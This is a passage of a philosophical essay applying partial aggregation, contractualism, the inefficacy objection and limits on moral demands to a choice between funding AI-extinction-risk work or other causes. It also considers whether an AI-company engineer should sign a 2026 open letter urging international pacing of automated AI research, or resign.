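The citizens' claims stay relevant because each citizen could die, and together these claims outweigh the patients' claims by five to one. The islander's claim also stays relevant, but it is far too weak to exclude the travellers' claims, so we can use the flight path. This undermines Curran's reply about the order of the steps, which works only if one measure of strength determines both whether a claim can be excluded and whether it can exclude others. Curran thanks Francis for comments in her 2025 article but doesn't discuss his view there.

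It can be hard to decide how to identify the people whose claims we are assessing. Suppose we know that a virus will kill Superman, who is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. We could give Superman a claim against certain death or give each of the two men a claim against a 50 per cent risk, and the choice can change what we should do. Francis proposes that each claim should match the person's own view of the risk they face. This gives a clear answer if everyone has the same information, but he leaves open what to do when Superman knows who he is and we don't.

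### Migraines and in-flight films

Francis's view has its most troubling consequence when the harms are trivial. In one of his examples, someone will kill a randomly chosen Californian, and we can either save that person or prevent everyone in Texas from having a migraine. Each Californian has only a minute risk of death, so no Californian's claim can exclude the Texans' claims. On his view, if there are enough Texans, we should prevent the migraines and let the Californian die. The standard ex ante view has the same implication.

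The philosopher Joe Horton thinks this is a decisive objection to partial aggregation. He thinks it would be bizarre to save a named person rather than prevent any number of migraines, but to prevent the migraines when we don't know who the victim would be. Partial aggregation was meant to stop small harms from adding up to outweigh a death, but they do when the victim is unknown.

Francis replies that the two cases differ morally because a named person who will certainly die has a powerful complaint if we don't help, while no Californian has one before the random choice. He also points out that if one person's tiny risk of death excluded trivial harms from consideration, we couldn't justify driving to the pharmacy for aspirin.

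He tries to support this with a real example. Air pollution killed an estimated 3.3 million people in 2015, and in-flight entertainment systems account for 0.003 to 0.01 per cent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems kills 100 to 330 people a year. Few people conclude that airlines should remove the screens. But if manufacturing them leaked a chemical certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for a ban would seem much stronger.

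The example is good evidence that people feel differently about known victims, but weaker evidence that they should. Deaths from pollution are hard to picture and to trace to one product, and nearly everything else we buy contributes to them. Suppose also that someone puts the chosen Californian's name in a sealed envelope. Francis's view then has the odd implication that we should prevent the migraines while the envelope stays shut, but save the Californian once everybody knows the name, even though the same person's life is at stake either way. This may still be easier to accept than saving Ted and letting 800 New Yorkers die, but it's a serious drawback for a partial aggregator.

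### Malaria nets

Real donors face a version of the choice between patients and AI research. In Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022), Marina Moreno discusses a philanthropist who can pay for malaria nets or for research on AI alignment. She uses a stricter theory than Voorhoeve's, on which we never add up claims and instead look for the individual with the strongest one. The strength of a claim depends on how much the person would gain and how badly off they are. Moreno concludes that this theory probably favours the near and medium term because our chances of affecting any particular future person are so uncertain, although at first it seems to support a long-term focus too.

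Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, argue that high enough stakes override ordinary moral limits. Moreno cites Heikkinen's reply that a person can accept that a larger catastrophe is a worse outcome without accepting that we must prevent it first.

*If contractualism, then AMF*, a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, applies contractualism, the theory that morality is about what we can justify to the people our actions affect. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Rethink Priorities asks what we could say to a desperately poor person who may die, or whose child may die, because we moved money from the charity to work on existential risk. The title is conditional, but even someone who merely suspects that contractualism is true has some reason not to spend everything on preventing extinction.

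It is less clear that each child has a strong claim to a net. Most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it. If a net costs $5 and the charity saves one life for every $5,000 it spends, as in Alexandrie and Eden's example, one net in 1,000 saves a life. Ex ante, a child's claim to a net is then about as strong as each person's claim to the policy in the extinction test case, which lowers their risk of death by 0.1 percentage points.

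A contractualist can still prefer the nets because the families who need them are very poor. She can also argue ex post that a million nets will almost certainly save at least several hundred children, while the AI policy will probably save nobody. But if she relies only on the size of each person's benefit, she has a much better argument against Arthur's research than against the test-case policy.

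### From one in two million to one in a thousand

The test-case policy lowers each person's risk by 2,000 times as much as Arthur's research does. The reduction is about equal to an average American's risk of dying in a car accident over ten years. Under the Sacrifice Test, a person's claim to that reduction is irrelevant if she would be morally required to accept the same risk, all at once, to save a stranger from certain death. At $7 million per life, that is roughly like being required to pay $7,000. Many people would say that she must if she can afford it. But this is much less obvious than in Harry's case, and a parent of small children might reasonably refuse. Even if the claim passes, it may not be relevant, because Curran presents the test as only a necessary condition for relevance.

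On Voorhoeve's formula, a one-in-1,000 risk of death is relevant to certain death only if people may weigh their own wellbeing 1,000 times as heavily as a stranger's. But then a week of flu, which counts as 0.24 if death counts as 100, would also be relevant, and 417 people with flu would outweigh one death. A partial aggregator who finds this unacceptable must either exclude the claims of all 8.2 billion people or, like Francis, treat a small risk of death differently from a small harm.

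Excluding them is hard to accept, and Curran herself discusses a similar case in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. She imagines a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing a city of ten million. A government can pay either for an engineering project that would make the city safe or for the treatment of one patient, Donald. The project lowers each resident's risk by one in 2,000, only half as much as the test-case policy. Curran agrees that governments seem to have a duty to deal with such dangers even if Donald goes untreated.

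She suggests judging whole programmes instead of single projects. A single project will probably save nobody, but a government that protects many places against natural disasters can reasonably expect to save some people eventually, and the strong ex post claims of those people can justify the programme.

This works for volcanoes because they keep erupting, but humanity can die out only once. Even if a government removed a 10 per cent risk of extinction, there would be a 90 per cent chance that nobody would have died anyway, so it couldn't say that it expected to save a life. (A programme that also prevented smaller AI disasters might meet Curran's condition, but then the reason for it would be those disasters rather than extinction.) Yet nobody has to accept a one-in-ten risk of death to save a stranger, so the Sacrifice Test would no longer exclude people's claims. If the two parts of Curran's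 argument conflict here, the Sacrifice Test seems the better guide, since it is very hard to believe that a government should treat Donald rather than remove a 10 per cent risk to everybody alive.

The table compares these cases, assuming as before that spending $10 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.

| Act | Fall in each person's risk of death | Car journeys with the same risk | Lives saved in expectation |
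|---|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 gift to AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 | 0.82 |
| Arthur's research | 1 in 2 million | 5 | 50 |
| The volcano project | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The test-case policy | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 8.2 million |
| Removing a 10% risk of extinction | 1 in 10 | 1 million | 820 million |

The first two rows clearly fail the Sacrifice Test, and the last clearly passes. The volcano project and the test-case policy are in between, and people who agree about Harry could disagree about them. On Francis's view, all the claims are relevant, so we need only compare expected deaths. The $1,000 gift would then be slightly worse than saving one person for certain. But his view counts every risk, however small, so it does not rule out giving up a sure rescue for a minute chance of saving an enormous number of people.

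It also matters who acts, because a government can justify its choice in a way that a donor can't. Moreno notes that people who refuse to add up claims can still agree in advance to a policy that saves the greater number, if it gives each of them a better chance of survival. If the test-case policy costs $400 billion and Americans pay for all of it, each pays about $1,200 for a reduction in risk worth $7,000 at the usual price. If the government instead spent the money on road safety or hospitals and saved one life per $7 million, it would save about 57,000 people, giving each American roughly a one-in-5,800 chance of being among them. The AI policy gives each American a one-in-1,000 chance, so nearly everyone has reason to prefer it before anyone knows who will fall ill.

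Donald already knows he is ill, so he can't be expected to agree. Moreno points out a similar problem with future generations. People alive today know they would lose from a policy that always favoured the greater number across all of time, and people who don't exist yet can't agree to anything. So this justification works best when a government sets its budget for the benefit of living citizens, and much less well when Arthur is standing in front of ten patients.

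The level of risk also matters, despite Curran's reply. Even eliminating the danger in Arthur's country would lower each citizen's risk by only one in a million. If safety work removes a fraction of the risk, as in Jones's economic model, halving a 10 per cent risk lowers each person's chance of death by 5 percentage points, 100,000 times as much as halving the risk in Arthur's country. Two people could therefore agree about Harry, the patients and how well the research works, but still disagree about whether to fund it because one puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and the other at one in a million.

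## One signature among more than a thousand

Someone can believe that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth a great deal and still doubt that anything she does will help. On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter to the US government, and their colleagues had to decide whether to add their names. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

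The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is very short. The signatories write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anybody to slow down yet.

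The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Not all of them expect pacing to work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

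OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment (Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development. It is hard to tell how much the letter had to do with this, since he also said OpenAI had helped shape its wording (Axios (2026), *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

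Suppose an engineer at Google agrees with the letter, knows nobody in Washington, and would be the 1,325th person to sign. She might reasonably ask what one more name would change, or what refusing a task or resigning would change.

### Children out of reach

People can feel that helping is futile even when they know exactly how much good they can do. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, gave 94 Swedish students 70 kronor each and an appeal from Save the Children. Students who read about one hungry child offered an average of 26.5 kronor. Those who read that their money would go to one of two children offered 20.2. (The students had envelopes for their coins, but the paper's discussion calls these donations hypothetical.)

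Not knowing which child would get the money might have put some students off, so a second study asked about giving to one particular girl, Nayani. On a scale from 0 to 7, 104 students rated the warm glow they would get from helping her. The average rating was 3.3 when she appeared alone and 2.5 when she appeared beside six other children whom the students couldn't help.

In the third study, 543 Americans rated their expected warm glow from 0 to 100. Each person first saw one of five cases and then the other four.

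| Children they could help | Children they couldn't help | Average when people saw this case first | Average when people rated all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 47.1 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 60.4 | 51.4 |

Apart from the 60.4, which could be due to chance, people felt less warm glow with each additional child they couldn't help. Comparing the cases didn't eliminate this effect.

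In two more studies, Västfjäll and colleagues replaced the six children who couldn't be helped with other pictures. Neutral shapes made no difference to the glow, but unpleasant pictures, such as one of a shark, lowered it about as much as the children had. So the participants' sadness about one thing seems to have reduced their pleasure in another, which isn't quite the same as a preference for saving a large share of a group.

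Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't let the people we can't help deter us from helping those we can. That is surely right, though their later studies measured only feelings. The engineer would make the same mistake if she refused to sign because pacing would leave other dangers from AI untouched. But unlike the participants, who knew that their money would help a child, she doesn't know whether her signature would help anyone, and the experiments don't show that this doubt is a mistake.

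### Beans and switches

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) gives the standard discussion of her doubt in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*. He thinks the doubt sometimes comes from what he calls a size illusion. For example, a man correctly observes that his gift won't make a significant difference to a famine, then wrongly concludes that it won't make a significant difference to anybody, when it may save someone's life.

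Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, also describes Glover's example of the bean bandits. A hundred villagers each have 100 beans for lunch, and a hundred bandits each take one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits take all the food. Glover concludes that we should count each bandit's harm as a share of the total, equal to one lunch, rather than as zero. He distinguishes such cases from ones with a sharp threshold, like elections, where votes beyond a majority don't change the result.

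This is harder to say about pain. In Parfit's example of the Harmless Torturers, many people each make an undetectable contribution to somebody's agony. In Kagan's version (*Do I Make a Difference?*, 2011), a torture machine has a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. If they all flip their switches, the victim suffers terribly, but one switch raises the current too little for him to feel the difference. A pain, unlike the loss of a bean, doesn't seem to exist if nobody notices it, so each torturer can claim that the victim feels no worse because of him.

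Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. Suppose we ask the victim after every switch whether he is in pain. He says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change after some switch, and Kagan infers that this switch made a difference he could feel. The argument is not quite conclusive, because someone in a borderline state might give different answers on two occasions when he felt exactly the same.

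The letter is easier to analyse, because the government either supports an international effort or doesn't. Even if no official would notice one extra name, some number of names may be enough to tip the decision. Newspapers also create thresholds by rounding the total. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), published the day after the launch, gave a round number, as most reports did. People who see only the headline will respond to 1,201 names the same way as to 1,299. The engineer can therefore expect her audience to be insensitive to scope, which is a fair reason to think her own name won't matter unless it brings the total to 1,300.

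### The twenty-fifth chicken

Kagan's main argument is that a small chance of causing a large effect can matter as much as a certain small effect. His example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 causes another 25 chickens to suffer on a factory farm. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold therefore causes, on average, one chicken's worth of suffering. This average is the same for any crate size, because if a crate holds T chickens, the customer has a 1 in T chance of affecting T of them.

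Strictly, whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on the customer's place in the queue. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, even the person who bought the fiftieth made no difference, because without her the next customer would have triggered the same order. Her purchase matters only if the total is an exact multiple of 25. If she knows nothing about the total, the chance of that is also one in 25.

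We can apply this to the letter. Suppose the number of signatures needed to persuade the government is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5,000, and that success would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8.2 million lives in expectation. If m other people sign, the chance of success is m/5,000. If the engineer signs as well, it is (m + 1)/5,000. She adds one chance in 5,000, however many others sign (as long as there are fewer than 5,000 of them), so her signature is worth

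8,200,000 / 5,000 = 1,640 lives

This is an enormous return on a few minutes' work, even though she is right to think that she will almost certainly change nothing.

Her share of the credit would be larger than the 1,640, since dividing 8.2 million lives among 1,325 signatories gives each of them about 6,200. But a share of the credit is no guide to what anyone should do. Kagan borrows an example from Parfit in which five people together save 25 lives, though four of them would have been enough. Each person's share is five lives, yet any one of them would do more good by leaving the rescue to the other four and saving a single person somewhere else.

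"Success" also requires more than the government's agreement. If the government agrees, but there is only a one in ten chance that anyone develops tools that work, and then a one in ten chance that governments use them in time, the signature is worth about 16 lives. If pacing could also backfire, as Sawyer fears, the signature is worth less. If a successful letter were as likely to raise the risk by 0.1 points as to lower it by that much, the signature would be worth nothing.

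### Eighteen thousand T-shirts

Kagan admits an exception. If a reliable caller told a customer that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, she would know that buying the 67th would make no difference. He thinks such cases are rare. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that they are common, because we usually know something about how far away the threshold is.

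In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. There is practically no chance that he will sell exactly 18,001 this month, so buying a shirt has practically no effect on how many he prints. By Kagan's reasoning, though, a customer might seem to have one chance in 5,000 of causing 5,000 more shirts, or one shirt on average. Budolfson thinks meat is similar, because shops and wholesalers always have some waste that absorbs small changes in demand. Elections in which one candidate has a reliable lead are similar too.

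The chance that one signature decides whether the letter succeeds depends almost entirely on how close the total is likely to come to the number needed. The third and fourth rows of this table assume that 2,000 signatures would be enough and that the engineer's forecast of how many others will sign follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100.

| What the engineer believes | Chance that her signature achieves the 0.1-point cut | Lives saved in expectation |
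|---|---|---|
| The number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1,640 |
| The same, but success with the government leads to the cut only one time in 100 | 1 in 500,000 | 16 |
| 2,000 are needed, and about 1,900 others will sign | 1 in 410 | 20,000 |
| 2,000 are needed, and about 1,400 others will sign | 1 in 16 billion | 0.0005 |
| No number would be enough | None | 0 |

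So knowing something about the threshold can make a signature far more or far less valuable. Budolfson is right that we can't assume the first row applies just because we don't know the exact number.

But the fourth row requires more confidence than anybody could reasonably have, because no one knows that officials would respond to exactly 2,000 names. If the engineer thinks there is even a one in 1,000 chance that the first row is right, her signature is worth at least 1.6 lives, and few people would think that five minutes of their time was worth more than a life. By contrast, the same doubt about the butcher would leave a customer responsible for only a thousandth of one chicken's suffering, and she might decide that her dinner was worth it.

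The last row is different because, if officials ignore open letters, no lives depend on whether she signs, and the number at stake is irrelevant. She can't be completely sure of that either, but if she keeps appealing to ever smaller chances that she is wrong, she will end up relying on the kind of tiny probability that many people refuse to act on.

### Ms Lavish and Ms Green

Julia Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, thinks that judging acts by their expected value gives the wrong answers even if the calculations are right. She says the problem also arises for signing petitions, but her main examples are about driving. Ms Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV for fun on most Sundays. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat and hardly ever drives, apart from an occasional hiking trip. If one of Green's trips produces the same emissions as one of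 Lavish's, the two trips have the same expected harm. If the women also enjoy them equally, then judged by expected value, either both trips are wrong or neither is. Nefsky finds it implausible to condemn Green and just as implausible to excuse Lavish.

Similarly, suppose two engineers don't sign the letter, one of whom has spent years campaigning for AI safety while the other has never done anything about it. By the calculation above, each of them fails to save 1,640 lives in expectation. The calculation ignores whether either of them has already done her fair share. This isn't a serious objection in the case of a signature, since signing would take each of them only a few minutes. It would be more serious if resigning had the same expected value, because the calculation would then imply that the campaigner should resign too, whatever she had already done.

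Nefsky's own proposal, summarised in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), is that an act can help without making a difference. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she uses another of Parfit's examples, in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man an extra drop, too little for him to feel, but Nefsky thinks that someone who adds a pint can still make real progress towards relieving the men's thirst.

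She argues that other reasons for adding the water depend on this one. If we tell a woman to do her part, she can ask why pouring in a useless pint would count as doing her part. If we say that pouring it in would express solidarity, she could express solidarity by holding up a banner instead and keep the water.

A signature is a better case for expression than a pint of water, because a letter works by telling people what its signatories think. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because he thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. The signatories of an earlier letter about military uses of AI, quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, accused officials of trying to divide the companies. They wrote that this "only works if none of us know where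 the others stand".

Glover calls effects that build on themselves like this spirals. His example is a party that loses voters because it has been losing voters. If every five signatures persuaded, on average, one more person to sign, and the new signatures had the same effect, each original signature would lead to 1.25 in total, including itself. The engineer's signature would then be worth 2,050 lives instead of 1,640.

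Nefsky's account explains why it isn't silly to add a pint or a name that probably won't change the outcome, but not how much a signature helps. The engineer could also use her time to brief a journalist or test a model for dangerous behaviour. To choose between these options, she has to estimate what each is likely to achieve.

### Somebody else would take the job

Nobody else will sign in the engineer's place if she doesn't, but somebody else will probably do her work if she refuses a task or resigns. Glover begins his essay with this excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will", and discusses a scientist who could take a job making chemical weapons. Glover thinks that if turning the job down would make no difference, taking it isn't wrong as far as consequences are concerned.

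The engineer can't work out the effect of resigning just from the harm her job does, because it also depends on who replaces her and how soon. Suppose that a year of her work raises the risk of extinction by one in a billion, which amounts to 8.2 expected deaths. If she resigns and her replacement does 95 per cent as much work, her resignation prevents only about 0.4 expected deaths a year. If Google also takes three months to replace her, and nobody does the work in the meantime, her resignation prevents about 2.4 expected deaths in the first year. But if her replacement is less careful and raises the risk by 10 per cent more than she did, her resignation adds about 0.8 expected deaths a year.

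The same goes for someone who works on safety. If she leaves, the company loses only the difference between her and the next-best candidate, which might be large if few people can do the job.

But every engineer can say that somebody else would do her work, and if they all refused, there might be nobody left to do it. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, considers what one person should do if the others are certain to cause a harm whatever she does. It concludes that she needn't make a pointless sacrifice, and that the others are at fault. This seems right when she has no way to change their minds.

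AI companies are in a similar position, because if one stops, its competitors can carry on. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, says in his comment on the letter that no actor is willing to stop alone. The signatories want tools that would let all the companies slow down together, so that none could use the others as an excuse. The engineer may therefore have a good reason not to resign, since others would do the work, but that is also a good reason for her to sign.

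Replaceability doesn't excuse everything. Budolfson points out that a man who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the others would have done as much harm without him. If the engineer believes that a particular task would directly wrong people, she has an agent-relative reason to refuse it, even if someone else would do it instead. It is less clear that she has such a reason to refuse ordinary work on a system that might contribute to a catastrophe years later.

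Refusing can also have effects, perhaps small ones, that remain even if someone else takes over the work. According to Glover, "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A manager who has to find a replacement may start to wonder whether anyone should do the task, and a colleague who sees the refusal may find it easier to refuse too.

### What would make signing pointless

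The engineer has a good reason not to sign if officials would ignore the letter, if it will certainly get too few signatures or already has enough, or if the same effort would do more good elsewhere. She also has a good reason not to resign if somebody else would do her work. A small chance of making a difference is a good reason not to act only if it is too small given what she would give up by acting and what acting might achieve.

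If we value a life at $7 million and signing takes $20 worth of her time, signing is worthwhile if it has more than about a one in three trillion chance of bringing about the 0.1-point cut. If resigning costs her $500,000, the chance has to be better than about one in 115 million. Many people wouldn't trust an estimate as small as either of these. Still, resigning needs a chance 25,000 times as large as signing does, so someone who signs the letter but keeps her job needn't be inconsistent.

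The defence from futility doesn't justify ignoring how many people are at risk, though. Suppose each signature had the same one in 5,000 chance of making the letter succeed, but success would lower the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points in a village of 2,000 people instead of for all of humanity. A signature would then save 0.0004 of a life in expectation, which at $7 million per life is worth $2,800. Signing would still be worth five minutes, but hardly anyone would give up a $500,000 job for the same chance of success. The engineer might feel equally powerless in both cases, because her name is one among thousands on either letter, but her signature would do 4.1 million times as much good when everyone is at risk.

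## How many drowning children must one person save?

By the last section's calculation, the engineer should resign if doing so has a better than one in 115 million chance of causing the 0.1-point cut. She could accept every figure and still think that nobody can ask her to give up her career at such odds. Her objection would be about how much morality can require of one person, however many others are in danger.

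The philosopher Peter Singer raised this problem in November 1971, when a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million people from East Bengal destitute. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* reprints his essay. He argues that if you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you ought to wade in, even though you will get your clothes muddy. He concludes that we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without giving up anything morally significant, whether the victim is ten yards or ten thousand miles away.

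Saving one drowning child is easy, but suppose that whenever you pull a child out, you see another one drowning. Each rescue requires as little sacrifice as the last, and no child's need is smaller because you have already saved others. In *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), the philosopher Garrett Cullity calls the result the Extreme Demand. It requires you to keep contributing until there are no more lives to save, or until your share of saving one more would by itself be a large enough sacrifice to excuse you. Missing a single film is never that large a sacrifice, so the Extreme Demand requires you to miss every film.

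A few people have tried to live roughly like this. Davis (2024) retells Larissa MacFarquhar's account of a young couple, Julia and Jeff. Julia had no savings because she had given all her money to Oxfam, so they agreed that Jeff would pay for anything she wanted. When she wanted a candied apple at an orchard, he bought it reluctantly and was shocked to hear later that it might have cost four dollars.

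### A ceiling on giving

Most people stop much sooner than Julia did. Someone who gives the same sum whether a hundred people need help or a million may simply think that her duty is limited. We can write this as

giving = the smaller of v × n and C

where n is the number of victims, v is what she would give for each of them if there were only a few, and C is the most she thinks she owes. If v is $1 and C is $80, she gives $10 for ten victims, $80 for 80, and still $80 for 200,000.

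This fits the bird survey in Atlanta if the shoppers would have given at least 4 cents per bird, because all three groups would then have reached the ceiling. It also makes predictions that the survey didn't test. People asked about ten, 20 or 40 birds should offer sums that rise in proportion, and someone who has just given all she thinks she owes should refuse the next appeal. (Baron and Greene's experiments generally counted against the related idea that people keep a fixed budget for certain kinds of good.)

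The Herrin interviews fit a ceiling badly. With a ceiling, payments should rise steeply at first and then level off. But when the number of deaths avoided rose more than tenfold, from 0.04 to 0.43 per 100,000, the average payment only tripled, whereas doubling the number from 4.43 to 8.93 raised the average payment by 69 per cent.

A ceiling on giving can explain why people give the same amount however many lives are at stake but, like a limited budget, it doesn't explain why they would be indifferent to where the money goes. The $10 million ceiling for the students who imagined running a foundation can't explain why most of them required the money to save more lives when the disease was deadlier.

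Giving What We Can counts 11,189 people who have pledged to donate 10 per cent of their income. Someone who earns $50,000 and donates exactly that share gives $5,000 no matter how many children are dying. This is not irrational, provided that she cares how many children the $5,000 will save.

### Counting yourself a thousand times

Why should there be a ceiling at all? One answer comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks that people have a prerogative to give their own lives more weight than an impartial sum would. Mogensen (2020), in *Moral demands and the far future*, puts a simple version of it into a formula. An act is required only if it maximises

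own wellbeing + (everyone else's wellbeing ÷ k)

where k is a number above 1. (Voorhoeve's rule uses a similar weight, but only to decide which claims to count.)

This formula sets no explicit limit on how many children one person must save, but it can imply one. Suppose that saving a child costs $5,000 and that a woman earns $50,000 a year. At that income, she values her own life at $7 million, and the value of a dollar to her is inversely proportional to the number she has left. Each child she saves is therefore a greater loss to her than the one before, and she must save another only while that loss is less than 1/k of a life.

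| Weight on herself (k) | Children she must save this year | What she has left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | $5,000 |
| 500 | 6 | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | $35,000 |
| 1,500 | 0 | $50,000 |

At a weight of 1,000, she gives $15,000 whether four children are drowning or four million. So a prerogative can justify a flat response to large numbers. It is harder to justify giving only $80 this way, since most of the Atlanta shoppers could have given far more before reaching any of these limits except the last. Even if they were saving the rest for other causes, they would have needed 187 similar appeals to use up $15,000.

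The response is flat only because each child costs the same amount to save. If a single act would save everybody, the cost stays the same while the benefit grows with the number of people, and a large enough number outweighs any fixed k. With k at 1,000, the engineer may keep her $500,000 unless resigning would save more than about 71 lives in expectation. For the 0.1-point cut, this raises the chance of success at which she must resign from one in 115 million to one in 115,000. That demands much less of her, but the answer still depends on how many people are at risk.

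Making k large enough that nobody ever has to give up their life for strangers would also excuse people from taking tiny risks to save them. Suppose that someone could bring about the whole 0.1-point cut, but only by dying. She may refuse only if k is at least 8.2 million. Mogensen points out that a weight of k also excuses a person from accepting a risk of death of n/k to save n lives for certain. Hardly anyone thinks she may leave the child in the pond to avoid a one in 8.2 million risk of drowning, which is about the risk of a single car journey, but a k of 8.2 million would allow it.

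Mogensen is mainly concerned with future people. If 10^16 of them could live, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. A person may then keep her own life instead of lowering the risk only if k, the weight she gives her life, is more than 100 million. He concludes that preventing extreme demands would require an obscenely large weight.

One could reply that she must die if that saves 8.2 million people, just as we might think a soldier must in a just war. Someone who finds this too demanding needs an absolute limit instead of a weight, and has to explain where that limit comes from.

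### The thousand-and-first child

Cullity looks for a limit within the duty to help. He begins by taking the Extreme Demand seriously, because if a child's need is my reason to save her, it is hard to see why it should matter that I have already saved a thousand others.

Cullity starts from what we can have a duty to help people get. If it is wrong for someone to have something, as it is for a gangster to have a working gun, her wanting it can't require me to help her get it. But it would be wrong to refuse a small effort to reunite a long-parted family. So it can't be wrong to have a family life, even though it takes time and money that could save strangers. Cullity rejects the Extreme Demand because it implies that this is wrong. We may keep our friendships, projects and other goods that matter enough for people to have a duty to help us avoid losing them. If we met drowning people wherever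 we went, he thinks we could perhaps spend our mornings saving them and our afternoons on our own lives.

Brand-Ballard, in a review of *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, isn't persuaded by Cullity's argument. Suppose you drop a bag of diamonds in a river. Some are yours, and you stole the rest. I still have a reason to help you recover your own diamonds, though the theft may outweigh it. Similarly, a defender of the Extreme Demand can say that a drowning man's friendships are a reason to save him, even if he should have spent less time on them and more on famine relief. Letting him drown wouldn't make anyone more generous. At most, we should save more altruistic people first. I think this reply defeats the principle as Cullity words it, but the Extreme Demand remains as hard to believe as before.

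In *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*, Koltonski agrees that people are entitled to live their own lives but denies that this limits their duty to rescue others. If unjust institutions are the reason so many children are drowning, the person who has to spend her life saving them is also a victim of those institutions. On this view, people who give up other careers to protect the world from AI have a complaint against whoever made the danger so great, but that complaint doesn't excuse them from continuing.

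### When the other bystander walks away

What other people should be doing can also limit what one person must give. Singer considers the argument that if everybody in my position gave £5 to Bengal, there would be enough, so I needn't give more than £5. Keeping the refugees alive for a year would have cost £464 million, which is £5 each from about 93 million people. If only ten million people give £5 each, nearly nine-tenths of the cost remains unpaid. Singer replies that £5 would be all we owed if everybody gave, but not everybody does.

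The philosopher Liam Murphy defends the man with £5. He objects to utilitarianism because it requires people who comply to make up for those who don't, not because it requires too much. He proposes instead a compliance condition, under which nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part from now on.

Keith Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, tests this with two passers-by, Jane and John, who come upon two drowning children. Each should save one. John refuses, and Jane saves one child and could easily save the other. Murphy accepts that she isn't required to. It is unfair if Jane has to do John's share, but *Fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) points out that the child shouldn't have to suffer for John's failure either, and has far more to lose than Jane does.

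Horton's own proposal is more plausible. He thinks it is unfair to make Jane do more than her share, but that the unfairness can matter a little or a lot. If saving the second child only gets her shoes wet, her complaint is trivial. If she would lose a leg, the complaint might be decisive, especially if John could have saved the child safely.

Cullity has another objection to fair shares. Once most people have refused, the rest can form a new group and divide the remaining work fairly among themselves. If ten million people are willing to help Bengal, a fair share is about £46. The fewer people who are willing, the more each of them owes, until we are close to the Extreme Demand again.

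Fair shares also fit the surveys only if the shoppers thought the smaller and larger projects cost about the same. A person's share is the cost of the project divided by the number of people who should pay, so it doesn't depend directly on how many lives the project saves. But covering a hundred times as many oil ponds would presumably cost far more, which would raise each person's share.

A programme to reduce the risk from AI might be more like that, because the same safety research would protect a village or the whole world. If it costs $10 billion, an American household's share is about $77. Suppose half the households refuse to pay, and the programme achieves nothing unless it is fully funded. The others could make up the shortfall by paying $154 each. Murphy's condition wouldn't require them to, although everybody would remain in danger, including the households that had paid their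 share. It would be a strange kind of fairness to spare those households another $77 if that left them at risk of dying.

Mogensen thinks fair shares are "toothless" once we include future generations. He uses an economic model in which every generation complies perfectly and the best share of output to save is approximately

(r − δ) ÷ (η × r)

Here r is the return on savings, δ is the chance of extinction in each period, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With r at 4 per cent, δ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1, people should save 97.5 per cent of everything they produce. Nobody is shirking, so nobody's shirking can explain why the demand is so high. In fact, the demand would fall if later generations were going to waste the savings, just as preventing extinction now achieves less if our descendants will be reckless. (The model leaves out growth that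 comes from better technology, and critics say that including it would substantially lower the figure.)

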